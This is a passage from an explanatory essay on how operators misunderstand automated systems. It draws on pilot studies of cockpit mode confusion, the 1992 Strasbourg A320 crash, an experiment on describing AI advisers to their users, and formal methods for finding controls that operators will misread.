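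An explanation as shallow as Kieras and Bovair's would help where more practice of the same sort won't. Someone who is told that the heating runs at full power until the room reaches the set temperature can work out that they should set the thermostat to 20 and leave it alone. They don't have to know how the thermostat senses temperature, just as Kieras and Bovair's volunteers didn't have to know what goes on inside an accumulator.

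### Explaining an AI teammate

The question has come back with AI systems that advise people, because operators usually can't see how such a system arrives at its advice. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (2025), Narayanan and Feigh tested whether it helps to tell people how their AI assistants behave. They recruited 80 people online to manage relief for a storm-struck city. In each of 12 rounds, each person placed food and a generator on a map and was scored on how useful the locations were.

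Two AI agents made suggestions, one for the food and one for the generator, and each was right half the time. Each agent also combined information about flooding and no-go areas into a summary map. For half the participants, the two agents always showed the same map, which was wrong in six of the 12 rounds. For the other half, the agents processed the information differently and their maps could conflict, so that when one was wrong, the other was right. Some participants in each half received a description of the agents' tendency to err and its effect on the maps.

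The description made no detectable difference to the scores when the agents agreed, but when they conflicted, the people without the description did better on average. These people also opened the sources of information more often and took longer over each decision. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the conflict made them wary, and that the description at first gave the others an "illusion of understanding".

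They still favored giving people the description, partly because those who had it improved over the 12 rounds. In the conflict condition, their scores rose by about 1.0 point per round, a statistically significant increase. The scores of people without the description rose by about 0.6 points per round, which was not significant. But each figure has a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The experiment ended too soon to show whether the people with the description would have caught up.

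The other benefits are clearer. People with the description decided faster, and in the conflict condition they reported less effort and mental demand. They also accepted the agents' suggestions more often. That helps only if the suggestions are right, and the description made no difference to how well people accepted right suggestions and rejected wrong ones. When agents are wrong half the time, an operator who works faster and checks less is not obviously better off.

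Kieras and Bovair's principle suggests why the description may not have raised scores. Their volunteers could tell what to do from an unlit booster light, but someone who knows that two agents sometimes produce conflicting maps still has to find out which map is wrong this time. The participants who had been told nothing spent longer looking.

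## Pilots and cockpit automation, 1988 to 1995

Airline pilots get lengthy instruction before they fly a new type of aircraft, and years of practice afterward. In the 1980s they began to move to "glass cockpits", where screens replaced many of the dials and a computer could fly most of the route. Earl Wiener, who surveyed pilots of these aircraft, reported that they kept asking three questions about the automation: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

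Nadine Sarter and David Woods, researchers at Ohio State University, tried to find out what prompted such questions. Their paper *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993) reports a survey, observations of pilots in training and a simulator experiment. They sent the survey to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% that it still had modes and features they didn't understand. Pilots with surprises to report may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole airline. The incidents the respondents described were more useful, because Sarter and Woods could base the experiment on them.

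### Targets and modes

The 737-300's flight management system steers the aircraft and sets its thrust to meet targets. For a quick change, a pilot dials an airspeed, heading, altitude or vertical speed into a panel and presses a button to turn on the mode that will meet it. For a whole route, the pilot types a series of targets into a keyboard unit with a small screen, then presses a button on the panel to turn on the modes that follow the plan. Abbreviations on a display in front of each pilot show which modes are active.

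A target has no effect until a suitable mode is on. Suppose an aircraft has leveled off at 10,000 feet and a controller clears it to 15,000. If the pilot dials in 15,000 and does nothing else, the aircraft stays at 10,000, because the system is still in the altitude-holding mode it entered when the aircraft leveled off. Sarter and Woods watched several pilots enter a target, forget the mode and wonder why nothing happened. They thought these pilots were treating the system like a human colleague, who would understand that they wanted to fly to the new altitude.

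Targets can also interact in ways that are hard to see. The keyboard unit has separate pages for cruise and descent, and a new speed entered on the cruise page does not carry over to the descent page. A pilot who slows down during the cruise may therefore find that the aircraft speeds up when it starts to descend. The system contains all the values, but the pilot has to know which page to check.

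Indirect mode changes, which the operator did not command at that moment, are the hardest thing to follow. One example is the switch to holding altitude. Another occurs when a pilot asks for too steep a climb in vertical-speed mode and the airspeed drops. To protect the aircraft, the system switches to a mode that restores a safe airspeed and lets the rate of climb change. The climb can then become much shallower although nobody has touched the controls. Twenty-eight of the incidents in the survey involved indirect mode changes.

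Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argued that cockpit automation had created new kinds of mode confusion. In a text editor, losing track of the mode does no harm until the user types something, but an aircraft that changes modes by itself can get into trouble while its pilots do nothing. Pilots therefore have to anticipate these changes as well as remember their own commands.

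Pilots can also trigger a mode change while trying to do something else. Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The A320 has a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft holds its speed by lowering its nose, ignoring any programmed altitude limits. Normally, a pilot turns this mode on by selecting a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob. But if the aircraft is within 200 feet of its previous target altitude and is leveling off, selecting a lower altitude is enough to turn it on. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know he was within those 200 feet, and so had no reason to look for a mode change. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

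### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods recruited 20 airline pilots for the experiment. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were experienced pilots just finishing their training on the aircraft, their first with a glass cockpit. Each pilot flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator that had the real instruments but did not move. An instructor acted as both copilot and air traffic controller, and an observer recorded what the pilot did.

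The flight included tasks and failures chosen to test the trouble spots from the survey. When there wasn't time to simulate an event, the observer or instructor described it during a quiet part of the flight and asked what the pilot would do. Pilots therefore had to work out the answer at the controls, as they would in service, rather than in a written exam.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. On seven other tasks, more than 14 had problems. Most of these tasks involved rare situations or required pilots to predict what the system would do next.

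### Aborting a takeoff at 40 knots

To start a takeoff, the pilot pushes the thrust levers partway forward and presses a button. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, then moves the levers the rest of the way. The effect of pulling them back depends on the aircraft's speed.

| | Below 64 knots | At 64 knots and above |
|---|---|---|
| Mode on the display | N1 | THR HOLD |
| What the autothrottle does | Moves the levers to takeoff thrust | Leaves the levers where they are |
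| If the pilot pulls the levers back and lets go | They move forward again | They stay back |

At 40 knots, then, a pilot who wants to stop has to both disconnect the autothrottle and pull the levers back. Otherwise the engines may return to takeoff thrust while the pilot is braking.

Just before takeoff, each pilot had to explain how they would abort at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 said they would pull back the levers, reverse the thrust and brake, but didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When asked directly whether they would also disconnect it, three of the 16 realized they had missed a step. Two more weren't sure and said they would hold the levers back by hand. The other four pilots gave the full procedure immediately, but one of them knew it only as standard procedure and couldn't say what it was for.

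Sarter and Woods concluded that 13 of the 20 did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff. The three who remembered when prompted had inert knowledge, which means they knew the fact but did not use it when it was needed. This could happen because the usual method works at any speed above 64 knots, so someone who had only practiced aborting at higher speeds would never have seen the levers come forward again. Denis Javaux later based a theory of such errors on the idea that conditions that rarely matter disappear from people's mental models.

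The display could have reminded the pilots, but only if they knew what to look for. Five of the 20 could name both mode labels that appear during takeoff, twelve could name one, and three could name neither.

These were answers to a question, not aborted takeoffs. In a real one, a pilot with a hand on the levers might feel them start to move and hold them back without knowing why. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who doesn't know the rule has no reason to be ready for it, but the experiment did not test this possibility.

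### Getting out of the approach mode

In approach mode, the autopilot follows two radio beams to the runway, one for direction and one, called the glideslope, for height. Once it has locked on to both beams, most of the usual ways of changing modes no longer work. The pilots had to say what they would do if an air traffic controller then told them to change heading and altitude to avoid other traffic.

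Three methods would have worked: pressing the buttons for abandoning a landing, turning off both the autopilot and the two flight directors (which display steering commands), or retuning a navigation radio. Only three pilots could name all three methods, three knew two, and seven knew none. The remaining seven named at least one method that would work and at least one that would not. Six of those seven thought they could press the approach button again, a reasonable guess for anyone used to buttons that switch things on and off. Others would have selected a different mode or turned off only the autopilot or only the flight directors.

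In their discussion, Sarter and Woods say that 14 pilots suggested at least one ineffective method, but their detailed results show this for only seven. The other seven may have guessed too, or Sarter and Woods may have counted "no method" as a wrong one. Either way, 14 of the 20 pilots were at risk of losing time in an emergency, when time is short. Six pilots in the survey had reported being unable to leave approach mode when they needed to. One crew, told to hold their altitude and turn left, tried two other modes without success and then switched off all the automatic flight systems.

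Sarter and Woods also made the glideslope signal fail at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope indicator and the steering bars vanished from the main display, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to realize something was wrong, although they were looking at the display. The only warning flag appeared on a standby instrument. Sarter and Woods suggested that removing a symbol is a poor way to signal a fault, since people are more likely to notice something that appears than something that disappears.

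### What experience taught the pilots

Pilots with about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits did not do much better on most of the tasks than pilots just finishing their training. Sarter and Woods found major differences in knowledge on three of the tasks.

| Task | New to the aircraft (6 pilots) | Experienced (14 pilots) |
|---|---|---|
| Had trouble using the navigation mode to follow a line leading away from a radio beacon | 6 | 7 |
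| Could not say what happens if the pilot asks for too steep a climb | 6 | 5 |
| Could not describe how to program a descent to avoid traffic | 5 | 0 |

Experience seems to have helped most with the descent, which pilots do routinely. It helped less with the steep climb, where the right answer was the indirect mode change that protects airspeed. More than a third of the experienced pilots didn't know about this mode change.

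The experienced pilots were also better at remembering to turn on a mode. Five of the six newer pilots forgot at least once during the flight, compared with two of the 14 experienced ones. But pilots in both groups made another mistake with targets. The pilot has to dial a lower altitude into the panel before approach mode will start a descent. Three of the six newer pilots and five of the 14 experienced ones did not do this and were surprised when the aircraft stayed level.

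Experienced pilots also made different choices when several methods would work. At low altitude, where looking down at a keyboard is risky, nearly all of them used the panel to follow the line from the beacon. At 29,000 feet, where they had more time, most of them typed in the new descent. Five of the six newer pilots chose the highest level of automation to follow the line from the beacon, but all six used the simpler panel for a climb, and five used it for the descent at 29,000 feet. These figures, which are Sarter and Woods's own, don't support their claim that the newer pilots tended to choose the highest level of automation whatever the situation. It would be safer to say that the newer pilots had not yet learned which method suited which situation.

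### Why mistakes survive practice

People usually correct a wrong belief about a machine when it does something they did not expect. Sarter and Woods argued that poor feedback prevents this correction. Suppose a pilot sees the climb become shallower and misses the small label showing that the mode has changed. The pilot may blame turbulence or a mistake with the dial, and will still believe that vertical-speed mode holds whatever rate it is given. The label is then less useful next time, because a pilot who doesn't expect a mode change doesn't look for one.

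They added two other reasons why a pilot might fly for years without finding such a mistake. The situations that would reveal it are rare, and pilots can avoid the parts of the system they don't understand. In the survey, some described the panel almost as a separate machine that they could escape to when the keyboard unit became too complicated. Avoiding the complicated parts is usually sensible, but it gives pilots less chance to learn them. After the simulated flight, one pilot remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this."

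The argument is plausible, and a wrong belief about a thermostat can survive years of use in much the same way. The experiment showed that pilots had gaps in their knowledge and that some missed changes on the display, but not that the displays had caused the gaps. Showing this would require having two groups of pilots fly for months with different displays and then testing what each group had learned.

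The sample was also small. If the 20 pilots had been chosen at random, the finding that 16 omitted the autothrottle would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. But the pilots volunteered after seeing notices or being approached by the airline's training department. Volunteers might be unusually confident about the automation or unusually keen to learn more about it, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. With only six newer pilots, the experiment could also have missed all but the largest benefits of experience. The numbers are better treated as evidence that trained, working pilots often had these gaps than as estimates for pilots in general.

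### Strasbourg, 1992

On the night of January 20, 1992, an Air Inter A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The aircraft was on autopilot and descending far faster than the approach required. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes how this could have happened even though the aircraft was probably working as designed.

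A320 pilots could specify a descent as a vertical speed in feet per minute or as an angle in degrees. Both used the same knob and the same small window, and a button switched between them. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, "-3.3" in the window meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, while "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. The name of the active mode appeared near the number.

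This resembles the delivery drone's dial, except that the A320's window did not look identical in its two modes. It had a label, and it showed a decimal point in only one mode. It would pass Dix and Runciman's test of whether a display holds enough information, but that test does not cover whether a busy pilot would notice the difference. Sarter and Woods pointed out that the two values sound quite different when spoken, as "two thousand five hundred feet" and "two-point-five degrees", but looked almost the same in the window.

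The button changed how the pilots steered as well as how they specified the descent, and this may have mattered. The autopilot followed a heading (the direction in which the nose points) when they used vertical speed, but a track (the aircraft's path over the ground) when they used an angle. Air Inter's procedure was to switch to track and angle before turning back toward the airport. But the controller was giving the crew headings, and investigators thought the captain might have put off the switch to make these easier to follow. He would then have had to remember to switch while correcting his course, extending the flaps and starting the descent.

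During his briefing for the approach, the captain had correctly worked out that the slope on the chart was 3.3 degrees. The descent rate that this requires depends on the aircraft's speed over the ground:

descent rate in feet per minute ≈ 101.3 × ground speed in knots × tan(angle).

The aircraft was descending at 3,300 feet per minute, three to four times the correct rate for a 3.3-degree path. The correct rate depends on ground speed. The aircraft hit the mountain at 190 knots, and if that was its ground speed, the correct rate was about 1,110 feet per minute and the actual angle of descent was 9.7 degrees. The inquiry gave the actual angle as about 11 degrees, which would imply a ground speed nearer 168 knots, as a headwind could produce, and a correct rate of about 980 feet per minute. The inquiry's conclusions, as quoted by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, give a normal rate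 of about 800 feet per minute, which would be correct for an aircraft that had slowed to about 137 knots.

The inquiry found that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in vertical-speed mode, but it could not establish how the number got there and kept three scenarios. In the first, the captain dialed in 3.3 for the angle but had forgotten to change modes or had pressed the wrong button when trying to change them. In the second, he meant to use vertical speed but absent-mindedly dialed in the number from his briefing. Only the first would be mode confusion, though the window made both mistakes harder to spot. In the third, he did everything correctly and an equipment fault changed the mode or the value. The inquiry considered this very improbable but could not rule it out.

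Whatever the cause, the crew had almost a minute to notice the steep descent. Their main displays showed the descent rate as a number and on a scale, where the pointer went to the end, turned amber and stayed there until impact. Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway. The captain noticed that the airspeed was too high and extended the airbrakes to reduce it, apparently without realizing that the steep descent was causing the excess speed. Nine nautical miles from the radio beacon near the airport, the aircraft was about 550 feet below the minimum height for that distance. Two seconds later the captain remarked that they would have to watch the descent, but the copilot was talking about their course, which probably drew the captain's attention back to it. An automatic voice called out "two hundred", the height above the ground in feet, one second before impact.

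Air Inter had also not fitted a ground proximity warning system, which alerts crews when they are about to fly into terrain. French rules did not require one, and the airline had decided against it after trials in the 1970s produced many false alarms. According to the FAA, the two pilots had never flown together before, communicated poorly and left out several of the calls they should have made to check each other. The captain had flown 8,806 hours, but only 162 in the A320.

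The inquiry also criticized Air Inter's training course, although it thought the course was among the best in the world. It found that the course put too much weight on how the systems worked and what to do when they failed, and too little on using them normally. According to the Ministry of Transport and Tourism report, serious problems with this generation of aircraft seemed to come more from misuse of working systems than from breakdowns. The course included only four approaches of the less automated kind that the crew flew that night, and pilots rarely flew them in service.

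The inquiry concluded that the design of the vertical-mode controls could have contributed to the accident and tended to make certain errors more likely, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*. The display was later changed to show vertical speed with all four digits, so the same setting would read "-3300". A pilot who had dialed in 3.3 and glanced at the window would be much more likely to notice the mistake. The change would help less if the pilot did not look at the window again, and the crew at Strasbourg had already missed an amber warning on their main displays.

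## Predicting which controls will be misunderstood, 1996 to 2011

Sarter and Woods found the gaps in pilots' knowledge only after the 737-300 was in service, when an airline can retrain its pilots but can't easily change the autopilot. From the mid-1990s, several researchers tried to find such gaps earlier, using the rules that govern how a machine changes modes. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, blamed mode problems on operators misidentifying the current mode, not understanding what it does, or failing to predict what the next mode change will do. An engineer can list every mode change a machine can make, so it seemed possible to work out in advance which ones people would fail to predict.

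### Conditions that drop out of memory

Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, studied the same family of 737 autopilots. He wrote 44 rules for when each of four vertical modes turns on, turns off or becomes armed (ready to turn on). The conditions for a single mode were scattered over several sections of the operations manual, which was sometimes incomplete or wrong, so he had to fill the gaps by interviewing instructors and a maintenance engineer and by trying things in a simulator.

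Each rule is a set of conditions joined by AND, OR and NOT. For example, vertical-speed mode turns on if the autopilot is leveling off, AND the pilot dials in a new altitude, AND the new altitude differs from the old one by more than 100 feet. Javaux measured a rule's complexity by the average number of conditions a pilot has to check before knowing whether the mode will change. If each condition in this example is equally likely to be true or false, the pilot always checks the first condition, checks the second condition half the time and checks the third a quarter of the time, so the score is 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75. For *n* conditions joined by AND, the score is 2 − 2^(1−*n*).

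Three rules had especially high scores. They were the rules for switching to another vertical mode when the pilot may first have to leave approach mode. Many of Sarter and Woods's pilots did not know how to leave it.

The measure works less well for the aborted takeoff. Javaux did not score this task, because his 44 rules leave out the autothrottle, but he noted that the pilot must first check whether the aircraft is below 64 knots. By his formula, this extra condition raises the score from 1 to 1.5, still below the vertical-speed rule's 1.75. Yet 13 of Sarter and Woods's 20 pilots did not understand it. Javaux concluded that the measure could not predict errors and looked instead at how often pilots encounter each condition.

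He proposed that pilots only weakly remember a rule they seldom use, and that they forget a condition of a rule if it nearly always holds. For example, the altitude-hold button works only if the autopilot is not following the glideslope. Pilots press the button several times a flight, almost always when this condition holds, so they eventually remember only that the button holds the altitude. If the autopilot were following the glideslope on one press in 500, the shortened rule would be right the other 499 times. On that one occasion, the pilot would press the button repeatedly with no effect. The aborted takeoff fits the same account, since pilots usually practice it at speeds well above 64 knots.

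Pilots also generalize from one mode to another. In several climbing modes, the autopilot levels off when it nears the selected altitude. After an abandoned landing, it does so only if the selected altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the climb began and the tail's trim is in a suitable position. Both conditions usually hold, abandoned landings are rare, and the other climbing modes all fit the simpler rule that the autopilot always levels off. Some pilots therefore expect it to level off after any abandoned landing, and may not notice when the aircraft climbs through the selected altitude.

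Javaux therefore advises designers that if a condition nearly always holds, the display should make it obvious when it doesn't. The 737 had a red light for the trim condition, but the light was steady, hard to interpret and outside the pilot's central vision, at a moment when the pilot would be concentrating on the main display.

Javaux said his theory explained most, if not all, of the difficulties that instructors and earlier studies had reported. That is weak support, because he knew about many of these difficulties when he devised it. But in several cases he predicted an error that nobody had mentioned to him, and instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena then confirmed it. This evidence is also limited, because his estimates of how often conditions held also came from instructors, some of whom rarely flew in service. He called the results preliminary and planned questionnaires and simulator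 experiments to test them.

Sarter and Woods's figures also don't show how the gaps arise. Pilots finishing their training knew less than experienced pilots about what happens when a pilot asks for too steep a climb. If pilots learned the whole rule and then forgot parts of it through disuse, the newer ones should have done better. The newer pilots may never have learned it properly. Javaux's theory allows for this, but the cause matters to an airline deciding between better initial training and regular refreshers.

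### Running the machine and the mental model together

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes how Degani failed to predict what his car's cruise control would do. On a rainy night, he set it to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles, by which time he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged. He took his foot off the pedal on an exit ramp, expecting to coast down to a low speed for the turn at the end. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over again. The jolt made him lose control of the car as it sped into an empty intersection.

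The table compares his situation with one that would have looked the same to him.

| | No speed set | Set to 40, driver overriding |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise-control switch | On | On |
| Driver's foot | On the gas pedal | On the gas pedal |
| Car's speed | 60 mph | 60 mph |
| When the driver lifts the foot | The car slows | The car slows |
| What a driver who has forgotten the set speed expects at 40 | The car keeps slowing | The car keeps slowing |
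| What happens at 40 | The car keeps slowing | The cruise control holds 40 |

Andre and Degani argued that even a driver with a complete and accurate model of the cruise control could not tell these situations apart without remembering what happened earlier. They thought the display should remove the need to remember. This standard is hard to meet in a complicated machine, but here a light showing that the cruise control was engaged would have been enough. An unsure driver could also have tapped the brake, which made this system wait for the "resume" button before taking over again, but Degani did not know there was any reason to be unsure.

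*Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) turned this kind of analysis into a general check. The check requires a description of the machine's states and the changes between them, a similar description of the operator's mental model, a list of the events the display reveals, and the task, meaning what the operator must be able to predict.

The check starts the machine and the mental model together and follows every possible event. If the operator can see an event, the mental model must contain a matching change. Events that look alike to the operator count as one event in the mental model. If an event is invisible to the operator, the machine changes state but the mental model does not. At each step, the check records a pair (*q*, *p*), where *q* is the machine's state and *p* is the state the operator thinks it is in. A machine with five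 states and a mental model with three can produce at most 15 pairs, so a computer can examine them all.

The mental model is wrong if the machine can change in a way that the model doesn't include. It is too coarse if the same event in the same state, as the operator sees them, can lead to results that differ in a way that matters for the task. For Degani's drive, a mental model that relies only on what the driver can see has a single state, "I am controlling the speed", for both columns of the table. The model therefore fails the check, because there are two possible results when the car slows to 40. Splitting that state in two would help only if the driver could tell which of the two states the car was in. This check includes what the operator believes, whereas Dix and Runciman's condition for a predictable control concerned only the machine and its display.

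### An altitude that no display showed

Degani and colleagues applied the check to the autopilot of a modern airliner, using the manufacturer's training manuals as the mental model. The task was to know at all times whether the aircraft would level off at the altitude selected on the panel.

As the aircraft nears that altitude, the autopilot enters a "capture" mode and begins to level off. It does this when the remaining height is about *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the rate of climb and *a* is the vertical acceleration it uses. If *a* is 0.05 g, an aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet per minute starts to level off about 780 feet below the selected altitude, and one climbing at half that rate starts about 190 feet below it.

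Suppose the aircraft is climbing to 10,000 feet at the faster rate, so that capture begins at about 9,220. At 9,600, an air traffic controller asks for a lower altitude. If the pilot dials in 9,400, the autopilot will capture it. If the pilot dials in 9,000, the autopilot goes back to vertical-speed mode and keeps climbing, with no altitude at which it will stop. The outcome depends on whether the new altitude is above or below the one at which capture began, which no display on the aircraft showed or recorded.

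The training manuals incorrectly implied that setting any new altitude below the aircraft during a climb would cancel the capture, even 9,400. Correcting the manuals would not have been enough, because pilots would still have lacked the number they needed to apply the correct rule.

Degani and colleagues also found incident reports involving this autopilot. In one, an aircraft was climbing to 27,000 feet when a controller told the crew to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialed in the new altitude during capture, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500. The incident shows that the mode change can have serious effects, but it is not an example of the ambiguity the check had found. Since 24,000 was far below the aircraft, even a pilot using the manuals' mistaken rule could have predicted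 the result. The crew either did not know the rule or did not think of it, and the slow climb was hard to notice.

### The least an operator has to know

The check can test a mental model only after someone supplies one. Researchers also tried calculating from the machine what its operator would have to know. Degani and colleagues give the example of a machine with three safe states, numbered 1 to 3, and one dangerous state. To avoid danger, the operator has to know whether the machine is in state 1, but never needs to distinguish state 2 from state 3. A display that shows all three safe states separately therefore gives more detail than the task requires.

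Combéfis and Pecheur (2009), in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, made a similar idea precise. They distinguished commands, which the operator gives, from observations, which are events the machine causes and the operator can notice. A mental model gives the operator full control if two conditions hold after every possible sequence of commands and observations:

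- the commands it allows are exactly those the machine will accept;
- the observations it allows include all those the machine can produce.

The second condition is looser because being ready for a gear change that never comes does no harm, whereas believing in a command that isn't available, or not knowing about one that is, limits what the operator can do.

Their example is a semi-automatic transmission for a large vehicle, with three gears in its low level, two in medium and three in high. The driver changes level with a lever. Within each level the transmission changes gear by itself, and the driver can hear it do so. Pushing the lever up from the first or second low gear selects the medium level, but pushing it up from the third low gear selects the high level. A driver who thinks only in terms of low, medium and high can't predict which level a push from low will select.

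A program finds the smallest mental model that gives full control by grouping states that might be equivalent and splitting any group whose members turn out to behave differently.

| Step | Low gears | Medium gears | High gears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group states that accept the same lever movements | 1, 2, 3 together | 1, 2 together | 1, 2, 3 together |
| Separate low 3, because pushing the lever there selects high | 1, 2 together; 3 | 1, 2 together | 1, 2, 3 together |
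| Separate low 2 from low 1, because shifting up from low 2 leads to low 3 | 1; 2; 3 | 1, 2 together | 1, 2, 3 together |

The result has five states instead of eight. The driver has to keep count of the low gears but can ignore the exact gear at the other levels. A designer could either teach drivers to count or put a gear indicator on the dashboard.

Merging states in this way can fail when one state is compatible with each of two others that are incompatible with each other, because there is then no single correct way to group them. Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2011), in *Learning System Abstractions for Human Operators*, therefore tried a method in which a program generates a mental model, tests it against the machine and uses any mismatch to improve the next one. Where both methods worked, they produced the same models, and neither was always faster. The new method also worked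 on two versions of an alarm clock for which merging had failed.

| Machine | States in the machine | States in the mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle transmission | 8 | 5 |
| Air conditioner | 154 | 27 |
| Alarm clock, larger version | 1,734 | 5 |
| Video recorder, with remaining tape | 3,352 | 2 |

The video recorder shows a weakness in the definition. Every button is available whenever the machine is on, so the mental model of it has only two states. Someone with this model would know that all the buttons work, but not whether the machine was playing a tape or recording over it. Combéfis and Pecheur had already provided for this by letting the designer mark the modes that the operator needs to distinguish, which the program then keeps separate. But the designer has to decide which differences matter, just as Degani and colleagues had to choose a task, and any important difference the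 designer leaves out will also be missing from the mental model.

For some machines, no mental model gives full control. Combéfis and colleagues showed this by making the shift from the second to the third low gear silent. Their program then stopped and reported a sequence of eight events after which pulling the lever down was sometimes possible and sometimes not. No training would let a driver know which, but the sequence could help a designer see where to add a sound or a light. Their examples were small, and they acknowledged that a system as large as an autopilot would challenge any such method.

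### Searching the logic of real autopilots

Nancy Leveson's and John Rushby's groups applied such methods to real autopilots. Both studied a well-known incident on an MD-88 airliner, summarized in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004). The captain had set the autopilot to capture 5,000 feet, but an adjustment to the vertical speed disarmed the capture without the crew's knowledge, and the aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude.

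Leveson's group modeled a small part of the flight-control software and traced the error to a flaw in the software's requirements. The programmers could have followed those requirements perfectly and still produced an autopilot that caught pilots out. The group also drew up a list of six design features that can lead to mode confusion:

- ambiguous displays or controls
- inconsistent behavior
- indirect mode changes
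- missing feedback
- limits on the operator's authority
- unintended side effects

An engineer can search a specification for these features without knowing what a particular operator believes, but many of the features the engineer finds will be harmless. For instance, an autopilot makes an indirect mode change every time it levels off at the selected altitude, and pilots usually want and expect that change.

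Rushby's group compared the autopilot with a mental model, as Degani and Heymann did. In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) describe both as machines with a limited number of states. They used model checking, in which a program explores every state a system can reach and reports any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. Here the rule was that the autopilot and the mental model must agree. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, the group's case studies covered logic from the MD-88, the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320. In *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises*, Rushby (2002) wrote that the resulting scenarios show where to consider changing the design, training or procedures.

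In the MD-88 case, both groups studied an error that pilots had already reported. Their work shows that a specification can contain enough information to reveal such an error, but not how many unknown errors the methods would find in a new autopilot or how many of their warnings would matter.

### Poor design or a faulty mental model?

Rushby thought that most of the surprises reported in the literature came from automation designed so badly that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately" (quoted in Bredereke and Lankenau), rather than from an operator's particular false belief.

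The hidden capture altitude supports his view. Pilots could not have predicted the autopilot's behavior from the display even if they had known all its rules, and the manufacturer's manuals were wrong about those rules. The cruise control is similar, at least for a driver who can't rely on memory.

Other cases fit his claim less well. The rule for aborting a takeoff below 64 knots fits in one sentence, and the cockpit display shows which autothrottle mode is active. Most of Sarter and Woods's pilots did not know the rule, though they could easily have learned it. Boeing research cited by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) found that some pilots wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitudes from the programmed flight plan. It also found that pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of the mode changes on their main display, even though a green box briefly highlighted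 each one. A pilot who understands the autopilot perfectly can still miss a change.

Javaux estimated that a 737 pilot would have to remember more than one hundred, or even two hundred, rules to know when each mode changes. Each rule may be easy to learn, but a busy pilot is very unlikely to recall them all when needed. If a "plausible" mental model is one that a busy pilot can recall, Rushby was right that better training can only partly make up for a badly designed autopilot. Testing his stronger claim, that most surprises come from machines no mental model could fit, would require a count of incidents by cause, and the individual cases support different conclusions.

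### Analyzing beliefs that nobody can observe

The main objection to these methods is that nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers have to infer one from training manuals, interviews or an operator's actions. Bredereke and Lankenau accept that this is difficult and expensive, and that the result may soon be out of date because people keep learning and forgetting. People also use a simplified version of what they know about a machine during a particular task. Wang and Pinto's *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) still describes models of people as much harder to build than models of machines, which engineers can base on their own designs.

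Bredereke and Lankenau reply that an imperfect description is still useful. If an analysis based on a manual or a few interviews reveals a possible confusion, other operators may well be confused in the same way, so the designer should look for the cause. This is a good reason to investigate the problems an analysis finds, but much less reason to be reassured when it finds none, since real operators may have beliefs that nobody thought to include.

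They also tried to define mode confusion without requiring operators to know everything. An operator is confused if the machine does something that the operator's mental model rules out, or fails to do something that the model requires. Someone who knows that either of two things could happen is not confused when one of them does. The definition covers only effects that matter for safety, and it compares the operator's expectations with what the operator perceives, which may differ from what the machine is doing. An analyst therefore has to check both whether the machine provides a signal and whether people will notice it.

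Bredereke and Lankenau applied their approach to Rolland, a robotic wheelchair that steers around obstacles while its user holds a joystick. The change to obstacle avoidance is indirect, and they thought users would probably not notice it. A user who kept pointing the joystick straight ahead would then pass the obstacle but continue in the wrong direction. The designers solved this by having the wheelchair return to its original heading if the joystick had not moved.

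This should help a user who didn't notice the detour. But someone who did notice, and wants to continue in the new direction, may also hold the joystick straight ahead, and the wheelchair will turn back. The meaning of "straight ahead" now depends on whether the wheelchair has just avoided something. The designers could watch users drive to find out whether this surprises fewer of them than the original behavior.

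## Displays that show what a control will do, 1992 to 2026

An analysis of a machine's rules can reveal that its operators lack some piece of information, but the designer still has to decide how to display it. A panel with a number for every possible question would be useless in a hurry. A display also can't fix every problem. In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro separates two main causes of surprise in the cockpit. Some pilots have a poor mental model of the automation, while others understand it well enough but lack information about its current state, or miss or misinterpret the information they have. Mauro argues that these problems need different remedies, and a better display most obviously helps with missing information. But some designers have hoped that a good display could also teach operators how the machine works while they use it.

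### Showing what the process allows

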